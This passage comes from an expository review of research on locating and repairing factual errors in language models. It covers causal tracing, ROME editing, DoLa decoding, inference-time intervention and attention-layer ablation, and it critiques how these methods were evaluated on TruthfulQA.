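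Much of the early evidence that hidden states encode truth came from artificial statements, often made by putting a wrong name into a simple sentence. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio and colleagues tested two open models on more plausible false statements drawn from tables of facts, and on statements made from the models' own answers to questions. The earlier findings held up only partly, and detectors still had trouble generalising to text the models had generated. A detector for a deployed model would probably need labelled answers from that model on the kind of task being checked, and those labels would also improve a classifier based on output scores.

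## Does changing the flow correct the error?

Information flow here means a causal route. If a fault in certain layers causes an error, correcting the fault should remove the error, and a similar change elsewhere should help less. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by making the repair, provided they also try similar changes in other places.

A score can also rise for other reasons. The modified model may decline questions it would have got wrong, along with some it would have got right. Or it may give more correct answers without anyone knowing what the change did. Both outcomes can be useful, but neither shows that the supposed fault caused the errors.

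### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact and then tried to change the fact there. To find the place, they used causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and save every hidden state. The model predicts "Seattle".
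2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved hidden state and let the later layers recompute. The effect of that hidden state is the amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last word after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

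They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value v. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) The key is the vector that reaches W at the subject's last word, averaged over 50 short random contexts. An optimisation procedure finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle" while hardly changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". ROME then changes the matrix:

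new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The new matrix turns k into exactly v. C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, a key perpendicular to k produces the same output as before. The output for a key of the same length at 60 degrees to k changes by half as much as the output for k, so an edit can also affect similar subjects.

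In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept their old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9 per cent on paraphrases but only 40.4 per cent on similar subjects. The edits generalised best when made at the subject's last word in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the MLPs there store the facts.

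These edits replaced facts with false claims, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They show that changing these layers can alter an answer, but not that a fault there causes ordinary errors. Barez and colleagues also report that ROME and similar early methods considerably damaged models' general abilities, although newer editing methods have largely reduced this damage.

### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

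In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing effect with editing success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing layer 6 should have worked best for the facts with the largest tracing effects there.

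Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8. These figures exaggerate the difference between the two factors, because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the last layer's worse results. However, they also used three other editing methods and four other editing tasks. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

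The researchers designed these tasks to give tracing a better chance. In the task most similar to tracing, they left the noise on the subject and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing predicted success in this task, but it added only about 3 points, and choosing the layer without tracing still worked better.

One reply is that tracing is useful on average even if it fails for single facts. Hase and colleagues partly agree, because tracing drew attention to the subject's last word, and ROME works better there than at other words. Another reply comes from the original paper, where Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. If so, an edit in one layer could override what other layers contribute, which fits the redundancy other researchers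 have found in recall.

This explanation fits both papers' results, but it makes editing a weaker test of where an error arose. Unlike tracing, which identifies the hidden states that carry a fact, editing shows where a new one can be written. An edit at layer 6 could therefore correct a false answer even if the fault was at layer 15.

### Contrasting late and early layers

Other repairs leave the weights alone and change how the model chooses each word. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the idea that later layers add factual knowledge to a guess that is merely plausible. Their method reads an early layer and the last one through the logit lens and favours words whose probability has grown:

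score(w) = log [q_late(w) / q_early(w)]

The method scores only words whose probability in the last layer is at least a tenth of the top word's. It gives all other words a probability of zero and uses a softmax to turn the scores into new probabilities. For each output word, it picks the early layer whose word probabilities have the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the last layer's, within a range of layers chosen on validation data.

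In the paper's illustration, the right answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State, and the wrong one is Seattle. With invented numbers, and a third city added, the calculation might look like this:

| Word | Early layer | Last layer | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.17 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Spokane | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 0 |

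Olympia overtakes Seattle because its probability grew more. Spokane grew most of all, but its final probability is below the cut-off of 0.05.

The method would favour a false answer just as strongly if the later layers had promoted it. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that an answer's growth across layers can reflect a fact or an increasingly confident mistake. When Halawi and colleagues gave models wrongly labelled examples, the resulting errors came from late attention heads, so amplifying late changes could make such errors worse.

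Chuang and colleagues reported large gains on TruthfulQA. For the first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the share of questions on which the right option scored highest (MC1) rose from 25.6 to 32.2 per cent, and the share of probability on right answers (MC2) rose from 40.6 to 63.8 per cent. But Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that the original code wrongly added up the scores of an answer's words without applying the softmax. Without that step, each score is the log of a ratio, which can be positive, unlike a real log-probability. Extra words could therefore raise an answer's total and give longer answers an unfair advantage.

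Da Silva and colleagues corrected this and tested ten models. Some of their results on TruthfulQA were:

| Model | MC1, ordinary | MC1, DoLa | MC2, ordinary | MC2, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 37% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 49% | 49% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 63% | 46% |

The method still produced substantial gains for Llama 1, but it had no effect on Llama 3 and made Qwen 2 worse. The researchers also found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers begin to rise at the same layer, whereas in the Olympia illustration the wrong answer is probable from the start. If both answers have almost no probability in the early layer, the ratio depends on tiny differences between readings that are unreliable at that layer.

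Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, did find gains for Mistral 7B, from 30.8 to 35.1 per cent on MC1 and from 48.0 to 56.3 per cent on MC2. They followed the original evaluation, so the scoring flaw may account for some of these gains, though perhaps not all, since correcting it left the MC1 result for Llama 1 unchanged.

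Their main experiment chose DoLa's early layer by its attention weights instead of its predicted words. One rule picked the layer with the most widely spread attention, and another the layer with the most concentrated. On Mistral, these opposite rules scored the same as each other and almost the same as DoLa. In LLaMA-7B, DoLa itself mostly chose the shallowest layer available. DoLa apparently doesn't need to find the layer where a fact enters, so its gains are not evidence that errors come from a failure at that layer.

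### Pushing attention heads towards the truth

Inference-Time Intervention, another method from 2023, changes the outputs of selected attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the procedure for a model with 1,024 heads. Researchers run the model on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and train a probe on each head's output. They choose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and subtract each head's average output for false answers from its average for true ones. This gives a direction u for each head. While the model writes, they shift the head's output o along it at every word:

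new o = o + α σ u

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along u, and α sets the strength of the intervention. In the results quoted by Chuang and colleagues, the intervention raised LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers from 30.4 to 49.1 per cent.

Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment with Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Shifting the 16 chosen heads worked much better than shifting 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. This initially suggested that the location mattered a great deal, but the comparison favours the chosen heads because the direction comes from the same outputs as the probe. In heads where the probe finds little difference between true and false answers, the direction is mostly noise.

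They therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Editing random heads now often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five matched this result, although none of the five had an accurate probe. So a successful edit at a head doesn't show that the head controls truthfulness.

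The experiment covers one small model and one dataset. Trained edits also make differences between locations hard to detect, because they can install a new behaviour almost anywhere. They learn from labelled answers, as did the retraining that Yu and colleagues used to repair recall. Removing a component, or restoring a hidden state from the model's own normal run, doesn't use labelled answers, so differences between locations are easier to interpret. Even then, researchers need to make an equally strong change at each location.

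Shifts of this kind can also fail outside the data used to find them. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors derived from one dataset often work less well on related tasks, and that developers get no warning when the vectors stop working.

### Switching off attention layers

Li, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*, tried the simpler change of setting the output of every attention head in one layer to zero. They then compared the modified model's accuracy with the original's, using GPT-3.5 to judge the answers. They tested 8 to 10 layers in each of four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

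Disabling layer 3 of LLaMA 2-7B-Chat raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 2 percentage points. Disabling layer 13 of Gemma-2B-instruct, which has 18 layers, raised its accuracy on HaluEval by about 4 points. No change improved Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA. Disabling some middle layers, such as 12 and 16 in LLaMA 2, greatly reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the first and last layers are the most likely to convey hallucinations and that the middle ones may contain factual knowledge.

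The losses show that the models needed attention in those middle layers to do well on these tests. They don't show that the layers store facts, since attention there may carry facts that the MLPs supply. The gains are much weaker evidence because they could be due to chance. On HaluEval, the researchers used 500 questions, so 4 points is a net gain of 20 right answers. Suppose that disabling a layer corrected 70 answers and made 50 others wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a gain this large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. With nine layers tested, the chance of at least one such gain would be about one in three. Asking the same 500 questions twice, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this problem.

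Even a reliable gain would not show that the layer produces hallucinations. In one example, LLaMA 2 wrongly named Georgia as the state that produces the most peaches, but correctly named California when attention in layer 8 was disabled. That attention evidently affected the answer, but disabling it changes everything the later layers receive. Adding a similar amount of noise to the same layer instead would show whether the correction depended on losing particular content or the answer was just easy to disturb.

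*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) reports that a decoding method based on skipping layers scored 41.7 per cent on TruthfulQA's MC1 measure with Llama 3 8B. It beat ordinary decoding and nearly all the rival methods, which included DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention. This result makes the method more promising as a repair, but it doesn't show that the skipped layers were at fault.

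### Better answers or fewer answers?

TruthfulQA accepts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model can raise its truth score by refusing to answer. Chuang and colleagues also counted refusals and measured how often answers were informative. They compared DoLa with an older form of contrastive decoding, which contrasts a large model with a smaller one instead of contrasting two layers. For LLaMA with 33 billion parameters, the results were:

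| Method | Truthful | Informative | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 62.5% | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Contrast with a smaller model | 81.5% | 45.0% | 62.7% |
| DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 8.2% |

Contrasting the two models raised the truth score by 19 points, but refusals rose by almost 25 points, enough to account for the whole gain. DoLa lowered the truth score and made the model answer far more questions. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, DoLa raised the truth score from 30.4 to 42.1 per cent while refusals fell from 2.9 to 0.6 per cent. That gain can't come from refusing more questions, but its mechanism is unknown.

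Li and colleagues reported only accuracy, so greater caution could explain part of their gains on TruthfulQA. Cheang and colleagues used refusal training, which is meant to make a model more cautious, so its success doesn't show that the model's recall has improved.

Huang recommends separate measures of correctness, informativeness, the share of questions answered, and faithfulness to a supplied text. Faithfulness needs its own measure because a repair can make the output match the text more closely while adding factual errors. If a passage gives the wrong date, a method that strengthens the passage's influence will make the model repeat that date more often.

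The best evidence that a repair can target a particular fault comes from Halawi and colleagues' experiment with wrongly labelled examples. Removing the heads that attended to the wrong labels helped far more than removing random heads. This repair involved no training, and the researchers knew the cause of the errors because they had put the wrong labels in the prompt. The evidence for StepFlow, which changes the flow between reasoning steps, is weaker because its controls tested the step boundaries more thoroughly than the choice of layers.
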